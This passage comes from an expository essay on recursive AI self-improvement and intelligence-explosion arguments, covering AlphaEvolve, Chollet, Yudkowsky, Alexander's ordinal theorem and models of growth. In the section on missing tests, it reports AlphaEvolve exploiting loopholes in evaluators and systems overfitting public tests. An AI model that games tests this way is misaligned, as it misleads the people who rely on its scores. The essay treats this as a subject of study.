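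So accumulation works best when the things people keep and reuse already work by themselves. An inventor who keeps everything ends up like Grace, so inventors need a way to tell which combinations work. The researchers built this into the model by consulting the recipe book, which already lists every technology, to choose the best pair in each round.

Because the recipe book is fixed, gluing also never makes an impossible technology possible. It only lets someone with limited pieces build more of the possible ones. That could still be a qualitative leap, because the working definition includes practical limits. Gluing makes premise 1 harder to defend, because after several rounds a developer who adds "more components" is adding finished arrangements, much as the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem built on one another's results.

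### The same loop in software

*AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that applies this kind of selection to computer programs. A user provides a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each candidate. A language model reads some of the better candidates and writes altered versions. The evaluator scores these, and the best are used in the next round. The search can make progress as long as some of the language model's changes are improvements, even if the model could not have produced the answer directly.

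Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. A typical problem asks for a network of 50 points with as many connections as possible but no triangles and no loops of four points. AlphaEvolve usually wrote programs to search for a solution instead of writing the solution itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one slow call to the language model could set off millions of quick tries. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments do well later.

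Better suggestions also reduce the number of trials needed. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of samples from small language models, whereas AlphaEvolve can succeed with thousands from stronger ones. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, and on a harder problem it never found the most elaborate solutions. A language model has learned from many working programs, so its changes are far better than random mutations, and we can't estimate how many trials it needs from the 10<sup>39</sup> that evolution took.

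AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It made an important calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. It also redesigned an optimisation program through 15 successive changes, and the new program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method for that case had needed 49 since 1969. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

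A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed gains in other fields. Errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%. A neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid went from finding workable solutions 14% of the time to more than 88%. The company picked these examples, so they don't show how often the method fails. But *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type built outside the company, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

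### New structure or better settings

A system can score higher without finding a new arrangement, just by adjusting the numbers in an old one. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied this in 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. They used a language model to classify more than 10,000 edits and checked a sample of its labels against human judgments.

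The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure were rarer but had about 1.5 times the odds of raising the score. The systems also wasted much of their effort. About 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, and the best program typically descended from the starting program in only four to six steps, although each run had 100 rounds.

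The researchers then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their settings with a standard method limited to 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run, so the later rounds had mostly done what ordinary tuning could do. This is a good reason to be cautious about headline scores, though it doesn't apply to the structure that the systems had found earlier in the run. The language models in the study are also now well behind the best.

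Matrix multiplication shows how large the difference can be. With the schoolbook method, the number of calculations needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n to the power of 3. By 1990, mathematicians had proved that a power of 2.376 is enough. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowered the power to 2.371177. That improvement is about as big as most others since 1990, but it came from better optimisation of a problem that other researchers had already set up.

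In October an OpenAI preprint, apparently the work of an unreleased model, lowered the power to 2.25, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an elementary proof of the same bound. This step was more than 20 times larger than all the progress between 1990 and August 2026, and nothing in the years of small improvements to the old approach had suggested it was coming. Georgiev and colleagues had made a similar distinction a year earlier. They found AlphaEvolve excellent at discovering the right combination of standard ideas, but thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. That limit applies to AlphaEvolve's way of searching, not to AI in general, since language models can also reason their way to a proof. The reinforcement learning that makes them good at this is a form of selection.

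### When the path is missing

Selection can replace a designer only if it has a test that can be run many times and is hard to fool, and a path to the goal on which each intermediate step scores better than the one before. The silent padlock provides a perfect test but no such path, because a partly correct combination scores no better than any other wrong one.

Sometimes a better score can create a path of small improvements to a new arrangement. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to arrange cylinders so that each one touches all the others. They based the score on the distances between cylinders, so every small move in the right direction improved it, and AlphaEvolve found good arrangements faster. If they had only counted how many cylinders touch, two that nearly touch would have scored no higher than two that are far apart. On another problem, AlphaEvolve stayed stuck at a poor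 solution until the researchers told it that a better one of a certain size existed, without telling it how to build one. It then improved immediately and eventually reached that size.

Evolution works without such hints. In a giraffe, the nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. The route was direct in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors. As necks grew, each slight lengthening of the nerve did little harm, but moving it to the other side of the artery would have required a large change with no useful halfway stage. Any anatomist can see the better route, but selection has not produced it in hundreds of millions of years.

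### When the test is missing

An unreliable test may be worse than none, because the search will favor candidates that exploit its flaws. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in their evaluators. For instance, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a list of points, a candidate can pass even if it is negative between them. Pelleriti and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in programming contests. When they rescored programs on hidden tests, they found that two of the four systems had fitted the public tests too closely on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system's public score improved while its hidden result fell by 1,610 rating points.

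Other tests are reliable but too expensive. Only a clinical trial can show whether a new drug combination works in patients, and nobody could run one for each of the roughly half a million pairs and more than 160 million triples that a thousand drugs can form. Fink and Teimouri suggest narrowing the search by treating successful combinations as single components, but each new combination would still need a trial.

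Programs for quantum computers are even harder to test, since today's quantum machines are too limited to run many of them and ordinary computers can simulate only small or special cases. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026), teams of AI agents write quantum programs and prove in Lean that each program is correct and how much computation it needs. The proof takes the place of running the program. The agents improved on earlier methods by a factor of up to 290 in quantum arithmetic and 11 in a simulation relevant to nuclear fusion, though by only 1.4 in parallel search. So a good test can exist even when there is no obvious one.

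A Lego objector can still reply, with some truth, that whoever writes the test has supplied the arrangement indirectly. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but most of their problems came from the mathematical literature and had a clear measure of success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. In cases like these, people do much of the design work by deciding exactly what they want.

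But saying what counts as success is often much easier than achieving it. Anyone who knows some algebra can check a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices and count its multiplications, yet for more than fifty years nobody found one that needed only 48 for matrices with complex entries. In evolution, nobody even wrote the test. So Premise 2 is right that components need something to arrange them, but this doesn't require someone who knows what the result will look like. Whether selection could also find new arrangements for AI depends partly on how well the results of AI research can be tested.

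## Whether a system can design one better than itself

According to premise 4, an AI system cannot find the new arrangement that would make it superintelligent. In most successful searches so far, people chose the problem and wrote the test. If premise 4 is true, an AI could never take over that work when the goal is a better AI. The premise is appealing because a maker seems to need more skill than the thing it makes. Some arguments for it draw on experience with brains and computer programs, and others are mathematical.

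### Brains and compilers

In *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), an essay for *The New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang asks what recursive self-improvement would look like in people, using IQ as a convenient measure without endorsing it. A person with an IQ of 300 would have to work out how to raise someone from 300 to 350, and that person would then face the harder problem of reaching 400. If this were like solving puzzles, Chiang argues, people should already have solved the easy ones. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, yet none of them has managed to raise anyone from 70 to 100, or to make an animal more intelligent. He adds that biologists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still don't completely understand its behaviour, which is a bad sign for understanding the 86 billion neurons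 in a human brain.

These examples mostly show how hard it is to work on a brain. Developers can copy a neural network, alter a million of its connections, give both versions the same test and keep the better one, which nobody can do with a brain. They have made networks far more capable without fully understanding how they work. Chiang considers whether a designer might only need to find a few "intelligence knobs", and although he wasn't sure in 2021 that there were many good candidates, compute and training data have turned out to be two.

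Chalmers had already made the general point in *The Singularity*, in reply to a critic who thought designing a superhuman mind would require complete self-knowledge. He argued that artificial evolution and machine learning can take a very different route from human intelligence, so the people who use them don't have to understand their own minds first.

Chiang's other example is a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. Suppose a programmer has a slow compiler and writes source code for a better one. The old compiler translates this code into a new compiler, which produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old one produces slow programs. If the new compiler translates its own source code, the result produces fast programs and runs fast itself. The improvement ends there, since translating the same source code again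 only yields another copy.

The improvement a compiler gains by compiling itself ends because a compiler is supposed to preserve what a program does. The programmer wrote the better method of translation into the source code. An AI that designs AI would be doing the programmer's job, as AlphaEvolve did when it sped up part of Gemini's training, so the limits of compilers are weak evidence of what such an AI could do.

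Chiang makes a better point about generality. The more a programmer knows about what a program is for, the better they can optimise it. A compiler for Halide, a language used only for image processing, can produce code that matches or beats what people write by hand, but Halide lacks the features needed to write a compiler. Chiang's examples of AI were programs that play chess or answer quiz clues, and he asked for a reason beyond such narrow successes to believe that anyone could optimise for every situation at once. Language models have since provided part of such a reason, because training them to predict all kinds of text improved many abilities together. An intelligence explosion would also only have to produce systems far more capable than people, which is less than the "infinite optimization" Chiang asks for.

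### Whether a mind can do it alone

Chiang also imagines an AI as good as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year. That amounts to a century of work, which at a thousand lines of code a day would nearly be enough to write Windows XP, supposedly 45 million lines long, but might never produce the breakthrough that a smarter AI would need. He thinks breakthroughs come from large populations. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953 and stayed active for decades, yet other people made the major discoveries that followed. Chiang suspects that matching humanity's innovation might take billions of human-level AIs. On this view, self-improvement happens across a civilisation, which uses each tool to make further tools, rather than within a single mind.

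François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, developed this view in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. So he thinks intelligence is always specialised for a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities. He concludes that a better brain in the same surroundings would gain little. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, Chollet adds that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He expects civilisation to build superhuman AI eventually, but he thinks such an AI could not design one better than itself, just as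 no individual human could.

Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He explains what is wrong with the appeal to the theorem by using a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a standard rule gives the next toss a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

of landing heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about 67%. Someone who always says 73% will do slightly better if the coin happens to have exactly that bias, but the rule can learn any bias. A person is more general still, and will notice if the coin keeps repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails. Averaged over every conceivable sequence of tosses, none of these methods beats guessing, because in most sequences the past tells nothing about the future. We don't live in a world like that. In our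 world one mind can be much more general than another, and that is why people can walk on the moon and octopuses can't.

Yudkowsky also points out that much of Chollet's argument would apply to chimpanzees. They too depend on their bodies and surroundings, and even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, yet humans became far more capable. The range of ability within one species is therefore a poor guide to what other minds can do.

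Chollet's argument about civilisation assumes that no single system can get much further on a problem than humanity has got by working together. Chess programs had already shown that this isn't true in general. Even one person can sometimes beat a crowd. The world chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online with the help of four strong players. Chollet could fairly reply that Kasparov wasn't really alone, since he had learned from centuries of recorded chess. But a language model also starts with a large part of what civilisation has written down, and its owner can run thousands of copies. The billions of failed human trials are also weaker evidence than they sound, since hardly any of those people tried to design a mind and nobody had an electronic computer until the 1940s.

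The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay, including the point that high intelligence alone rarely explains why someone changed history, but he disagreed with Chollet's claim that science advances at a linear rate. Barak thinks science speeds up because people use its results to do more science. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build better computers, which run simulations for physicists. He expects this to continue mainly through better tools rather than simulated geniuses.

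Chollet can still reasonably hold that AI is improved in companies and universities, with machines, money and many people, and not in one isolated mind. But this doesn't support premise 4 unless there is some part of the work that AI systems can't take over, and his essay doesn't identify one. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might become only fifty times faster, since their experiments would still take time. On that guess, the experiments would limit the speedup without preventing it.

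### A machine that nobody can describe

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi made a simpler argument in a 2026 video for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. She says that people who expect AI to become smarter than us by 2030 rely on recursive self-improvement, but that none of them know exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter one: "If they did, they would have done that already." She concludes that the prediction is pure speculation and gives us no rational basis for concern.

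Häggström, a mathematician at the same institute, replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that this argument isn't specific to AI. If people knew exactly how to build a technology, they would usually have built it, so the argument would let us ignore every technology that doesn't exist yet. The paper's example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. By Hattiangadi's standard, that warning had no rational basis because nobody had built one.

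Häggström is right that the argument proves too much, but his example only partly supports him. By August 1939 physicists had discovered fission, so Szilard could name the reaction that a bomb would use. A defender of Hattiangadi could say that AI today is closer to 1933, when physicists knew the atom held energy but not how to release it. But Rutherford's confident prediction that year was wrong within a day, so the comparison would show only that nobody should be confident about dates such as 2030.

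A more direct problem is that the argument assumes builders need to know a machine's operations before they can build it. Training has produced language models that can translate sentences, even though nobody could have written down the operations they use to do so.

### Machines of a higher class

The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord has tried to show that an intelligence explosion is impossible by using the theory of computation. This theory sorts machines into classes according to which problems they could solve if time were no object. An ordinary computer with as much memory as it needs belongs to the class of Turing machines. Some problems are too hard for the whole class. For instance, no Turing machine can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. A machine that could do so would belong to a higher class. The argument then goes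 roughly as follows:

1. An AI that runs on ordinary computers is in the Turing class.
2. If it designs a new machine by writing code, the code completely describes what the new machine does.
3. The AI could follow that code itself, one step at a time, and get the same answers.
4. So the new machine is not in a higher class than its designer.
5. Superintelligence would require a higher class.
6. So AI can never produce superintelligence.

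The first four steps are sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a linear-bounded automaton, a computer whose memory can't exceed a fixed multiple of the length of its input, which cannot create a Turing machine. This example is awkward for a Lego objector, because the automaton could print every instruction of a Turing machine. The only thing it couldn't supply is the memory, which is a component.

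The argument fails at step 5. As Chalmers points out, if human brains are in the Turing class, then so are the brains of mice and apes, and so was Einstein's. Intelligence varies enormously within the class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the top of it. Bringsjord also believes that people are in a higher class than any AI can reach. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this, and adds that if our brains use some natural process that no Turing machine can imitate, engineers might build the same process into an AI. An AI that could run experiments might do this itself, because the proof covers only what a machine can create through its own calculations and digital signals.

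*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), a survey of possible limits on self-improvement, contains two related arguments. One is a short proof by contradiction that a program can't become able to solve a new problem by rewriting itself. If a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so it could solve the problem all along. This is true only if "can solve" includes everything a system could do through its successors. The working definition of a qualitative leap leaves successors out, so by that definition the rewritten program has gained an ability.

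The other argument, from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, measures a program by the length of its shortest possible description. The nth program in a chain of self-improvements can be described by giving the first program and the number n, which takes only about log<sub>2</sub> n binary digits to write. A million generations would therefore add about 20 digits. But description length is a bad measure of ability. For example, Hutter's program that plays perfect chess by trying every line of play is very short. The calculation also assumes that the programs receive no outside information, whereas AI systems learn from new data.

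### A designer that outranks its creation

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) contains a more interesting theorem. It uses ordinals, numbers that continue after all the whole numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually much larger ones.

Samuel Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that runs forever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω. A program counts as an ordinal program if everything it prints is an ordinal program, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals whose programs it prints. Writing programs for much larger ordinals requires noticing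 the pattern in all the tricks used so far and going beyond it. Alexander therefore proposes to measure an agent's intelligence by the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it knows a program for.

Now suppose that a designer, X, creates an agent, Y. X knows Y's code, and also knows that Y is truthful, in the sense that everything Y claims to know is true. Then X must be more intelligent than Y by this measure:

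1. Imagine that Y spends eternity listing every ordinal program it knows.
2. Because X knows Y's code, X can write a program P that would print exactly this list. X doesn't have to run P.
3. Because X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything on the list really is an ordinal program.
4. By the definition above, P is then an ordinal program too, and X knows this.
5. P stands for an ordinal above everything on Y's list, so X ranks above Y.

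If Y designs another agent on the same terms, that agent ranks below Y, and so on. A decreasing sequence of ordinals must end, so any chain of such designers must end too. For example, a countdown from ω must first drop to some whole number, which leaves only finitely many steps.

Alexander took this as a reason for scepticism about an intelligence explosion, though not a complete refutation. If two designers each write half of the code and keep it secret from the other, neither knows all of it, so the proof doesn't apply. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares this with the principle, from Darwin's time, that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another.

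The proof does not apply to trained AI systems either, because step 3 fails when nobody knows that a system is truthful. Language models make false statements, and developers can test how often, but testing can't guarantee that everything a model says is true. Step 2 still holds, because a developer can read and copy every parameter, even though nobody understands the billions of them. Random choices during training don't invalidate the proof. If X knows only that Y is one of several possible agents and still knows that Y is truthful, then X must know that all of them are, and the proof works for each. The theorem also assumes agents that know every logical consequence of what they know, and no real system does.

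Even where the theorem holds, Alexander notes that Y could be much faster than X and better at solving problems in practice. X ranks higher because of what it could deduce with unlimited time. Y could still be a qualitative leap over X by the working definition.

*Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such a program has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. A system that gives up this guarantee and relies on tests can accept those improvements, but it will also accept some mistakes. The 2015 survey warns that small errors could build up unnoticed over many generations, until a system can no longer judge its successors properly.

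### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann studied whether machines can make things more complex than themselves. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was struck that factories are more complicated than the products they make, so complexity seems to fall at each step, while organisms reproduce without a factory and their descendants can become more complex over many generations.

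In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann explained how a machine could do the same. It needs a part that builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and another part that copies the instructions. If the instructions describe the machine itself, it builds a duplicate and gives it a copy of the instructions. If someone adds a description of a component that the machine lacks, its offspring will have that component, and so will their offspring, without the original machine needing to understand it.

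Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can make only machines simpler than themselves. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute essay, he said that machines above that size can make others "more complex and of higher potentialities than" themselves if the process is "properly arranged", so he did not think size alone was enough.

This answers the general intuition behind premise 4, because it shows that a machine making a more complex one is logically possible. It is weaker evidence about intelligence. Von Neumann's machine builds whatever its instructions describe, so building a better machine requires better instructions. In living things, these come from mutation and selection. An AI that improved itself would have to find them through research, and nobody knows where the threshold for that lies.

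### Learning Go from the rules

In 2017 DeepMind produced a system that found such improvements itself, at least for the board game Go. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had started by studying a large collection of human games. MIRI describes how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules and was far better than any person after three days of playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A few months later, AlphaZero used much the same method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

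The method trains a neural network to pick out good moves in a position and estimate who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore many possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to favor the moves the search chose and to predict the actual winner. With the improved network, the search finds better moves, which are used in the next round of training.

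None of the engineers could have beaten AlphaZero or taught it the strategies it discovered. So a system can surpass what its makers know by learning from its own play. But AlphaZero didn't redesign itself. The engineers wrote the search and the learning method and chose the network's architecture, and training changed only the network's parameters. AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to only part of premise 4.

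Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and more general problems, and asks why a future system couldn't surpass human methods of reasoning and science just as AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go. Chiang would answer that AlphaGo Zero's result is one more success on a specialised task. Go does have unusual advantages for a program learning to play it. The rules settle who has won, a computer can simulate a game perfectly and quickly, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

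Other fields share some of these advantages. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a mathematical proof as reliably as the rules of Go decide a game, and AI has since made great progress in mathematics. But mathematics has no opponent, so a person or a program has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty. A business plan or a novel doesn't even have a fixed winning condition.

Research on AI lies in between. Making training code run faster without changing its results is quite like a game, since a computer can measure the improvement within minutes. Choosing a better architecture is much less like a game, because the real test is a full-sized training run, which is far too expensive to repeat millions of times. Small runs can be misleading because the advantages of some designs appear only at scale. It may also be unclear which of two systems is better. The 2015 survey raises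 the questions of how a designer should compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and how the designer could test for a level of intelligence above its own.

Self-play can also leave gaps that its own tests don't reveal. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program trained in a similar way to AlphaZero and normally far better than any human. He used a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. The final score exposed KataGo's mistake, but a flawed test of research ability might never expose the mistakes of the system being tested.

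## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Even if the Lego objection fails completely and every AI system can design one better than itself, an intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because each improvement could be smaller than the last or take longer to find. Progress would then continue indefinitely but keep slowing. An explosion depends on how large the improvements are and how soon they come, which Good left open.

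### One more layer of uranium

Yudkowsky uses the Chicago pile to show how much can depend on a small difference. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes. In his *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), adding one more brick or pulling out another twelve inches of control rod moves k from 0.9994 to 1.0006.

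These numbers differ by about 0.1%. At 0.9994, a stray neutron sets off about 1,700 splits on average before the chain dies out. At 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles every two minutes until someone intervenes.

Pulling out a control rod, rather than adding a brick, started the real reaction. Yudkowsky explains that rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held k below 1 while the physicists added the 57th layer. Fermi then had the last rod pulled out in steps. After each step the radiation rose and levelled off, until at 3:25 p.m. it kept rising.

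The last layer of bricks was much like the earlier ones, so premise 1 of the Lego objection is true of the pile. The pile still did something new, so premise 1 alone gives little support to the conclusion. A Lego objector can fairly point out that physicists had designed the layout, with graphite between the uranium. But once they had that design, they only had to add more layers.

Applying this to AI also assumes that improvements trigger more improvements at a steady rate. Each uranium atom is as easy to split as the last, but as Yudkowsky acknowledges, nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each round needs a new invention. An AI's k could therefore fall as the easy inventions run out. Another difference is that Fermi could calculate k from well-tested physics. One reader of the 2008 post objected that Yudkowsky had no comparable model to put numbers on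 his prediction. Yudkowsky still had none in 2013, when he called the size of the returns an open problem.

### Ten units at first

The same factor gives a simple model of self-improvement. Suppose the first round of redesign adds 10 units of ability, and each later round adds k times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is

10 × (1 − k<sup>n</sup>) / (1 − k)

or simply 10n if k is exactly 1.

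| k | Gain after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 61 | 573 | 11,639 | none |

With k = 0.5, every system designs a better one, forever, but the total gain never exceeds 20. Premise 4 is false in this case, yet there is still no explosion.

Yudkowsky gives a real example of a low k, an optimizing compiler, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of his exchanges with the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose the compiler always runs out of time before it has tried every way to speed up a program. If k is 0.2, it becomes 20% faster when it compiles itself. It can then try 20% more ideas in the same time, so the next version is 24% faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8% faster, and later versions approach a limit of 25%.

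The same chapter describes EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules for writing new rules. It became champion at a space-war game without having played a human. But its improvements led to too few new ones, and its progress stalled even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules. Yudkowsky is therefore not committed to the view that every program able to modify itself will improve at an accelerating rate. In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he told Hanson that "most AIs won't hockey-stick".

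The process in the row for k = 0.9 also fades, but only after gaining ten times as much in total as it did in the first round. With k = 0.99, it would gain a hundred times as much. Either could be enough for a qualitative leap. It is also hard to tell early on whether a process will fade or accelerate. After five rounds, the gains are 41 for k = 0.9 and 61 for k = 1.1, and nobody can measure the ability of AI systems precisely enough to be sure of such a difference.

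### Growth as a curve

Economists usually describe the same feedback with a smooth curve:

dI/dt = cI<sup>r</sup>

I is the system's ability, dI/dt is how fast that ability grows, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much an increase in ability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, ability doesn't affect the pace and growth is linear. If r is 1, a system with twice the ability improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. The table assumes that I starts at 1 and c is 1 per year.

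| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 14 months | 19 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 9 hours |

When r is below 1, growth can be faster than a straight line, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. With r = 2, that period is exactly one year, and the curve approaches a vertical line at its end. Few people who use such models think ability would really become infinite. Something the model leaves out must have taken over by that date.

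In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten considered much weaker feedback, in which the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A system with an intelligence of a million would then improve only six times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10, whereas with r = 1 it would improve 100,000 times as fast. Intelligence at time T would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than linear growth.

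Felten's evidence was that chess programs gained rating points at a steady rate for more than 30 years, even though their computing power grew exponentially and their algorithms improved at a similar pace. He found it "very plausible" that designing machines has the same diminishing returns, though he said nobody could know for sure.

But a chess rating, as Forethought points out, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating a particular opponent. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially. The same history shows linear or exponential progress depending on the scale, and neither scale measures how much sooner the next improvement arrives, which is what matters here. Felten's equation is a real possibility, but chess is weak evidence for it.

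### How long each round takes

A smooth curve also doesn't show that self-improvement happens in rounds. In each round, an AI system has to find an improvement, and someone or something has to build and train the new system before it can start work. Forethought's 2026 paper calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can ever approach a vertical line.

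If every round of self-improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, however short, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite too, even if each gain is much larger than the one before. A vertical line requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. But if the second round takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, the total grows without limit, so there is no vertical line.

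If the rounds shrink fast enough, the gains don't need to grow. Adding 10 units each round, as in the row for k = 1, would reach infinity within those two years. The row for k = 1.1 would never reach infinity if its rounds stayed the same length. The row for k = 0.9 would not reach it at any speed, because its gains add up to only 100.

The uranium pile shows that the length of a round matters a lot even when growth stays finite. Most neutrons appear as soon as an atom splits, but about 0.6% come later, when the fragments decay. Fermi's pile needed those late neutrons to keep going, which is why its neutron output took two minutes to double. Yudkowsky notes that a pile with the same k of 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. Both piles need more than a thousand rounds to double, but the faster pile's rounds are about a thousand times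 shorter. He compares the faster pile to an AI that can improve itself through software without waiting for new chip factories.

A round of improvement in AI research can take anywhere from seconds to decades. An agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools almost immediately, a better pre-training method takes months to produce results, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Forethought expects the quick rounds to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, and the slower ones to reach a minimum length. It describes four phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research, and its growth rate rises as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off.

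This result rules out the most extreme version of the explosion, but it is not very reassuring. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would still happen in a year.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

David Chalmers stated a condition under which the feedback would be strong enough. According to his proportionality thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A system that is 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design one 10% more intelligent than itself. If the starting level is 100, the next levels are 110, 121 and about 133. The gains are 10, 11 and 12.1, which match the row for k = 1.1. After 25 rounds, the system would be more than ten times as intelligent as the first one.

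The row for k = 1 fails Chalmers's condition even though the gains never shrink, because 10 units is 10% of 100 but only 5% of 200. Chalmers called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to the thesis, in a passage quoted in *Why AI may not foom* (2013). He answered that returns might well increase instead. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

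*Why AI may not foom* adds that proportional growth can be slow. Suppose an AI appears after 80 years of research and is as good at research as everyone in the field combined. In its first year it adds one year of work to the 80 already done, an increase of about 1.25%. At that rate, doubling the quality of its software would take more than half a century. The calculation assumes that the AI has a fixed amount of hardware and works no faster than the people it replaces. Its owners could change both, and in the post's model an AI with twice the hardware improves twice as fast. Still, the calculation is a good reason to doubt that something dramatic must happen when AI matches human researchers.

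### Thorstad's case against it

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case against these growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a meaningful idea, but he disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

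He thinks the Turing example supports very little. It is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the returns stay high through many later rounds. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design anything similar. And if Turing could do what almost nobody else could, the difference in design ability may not have been small. These objections seem right to me. They don't show that the thesis is false, but they leave it without much support from Chalmers's example.

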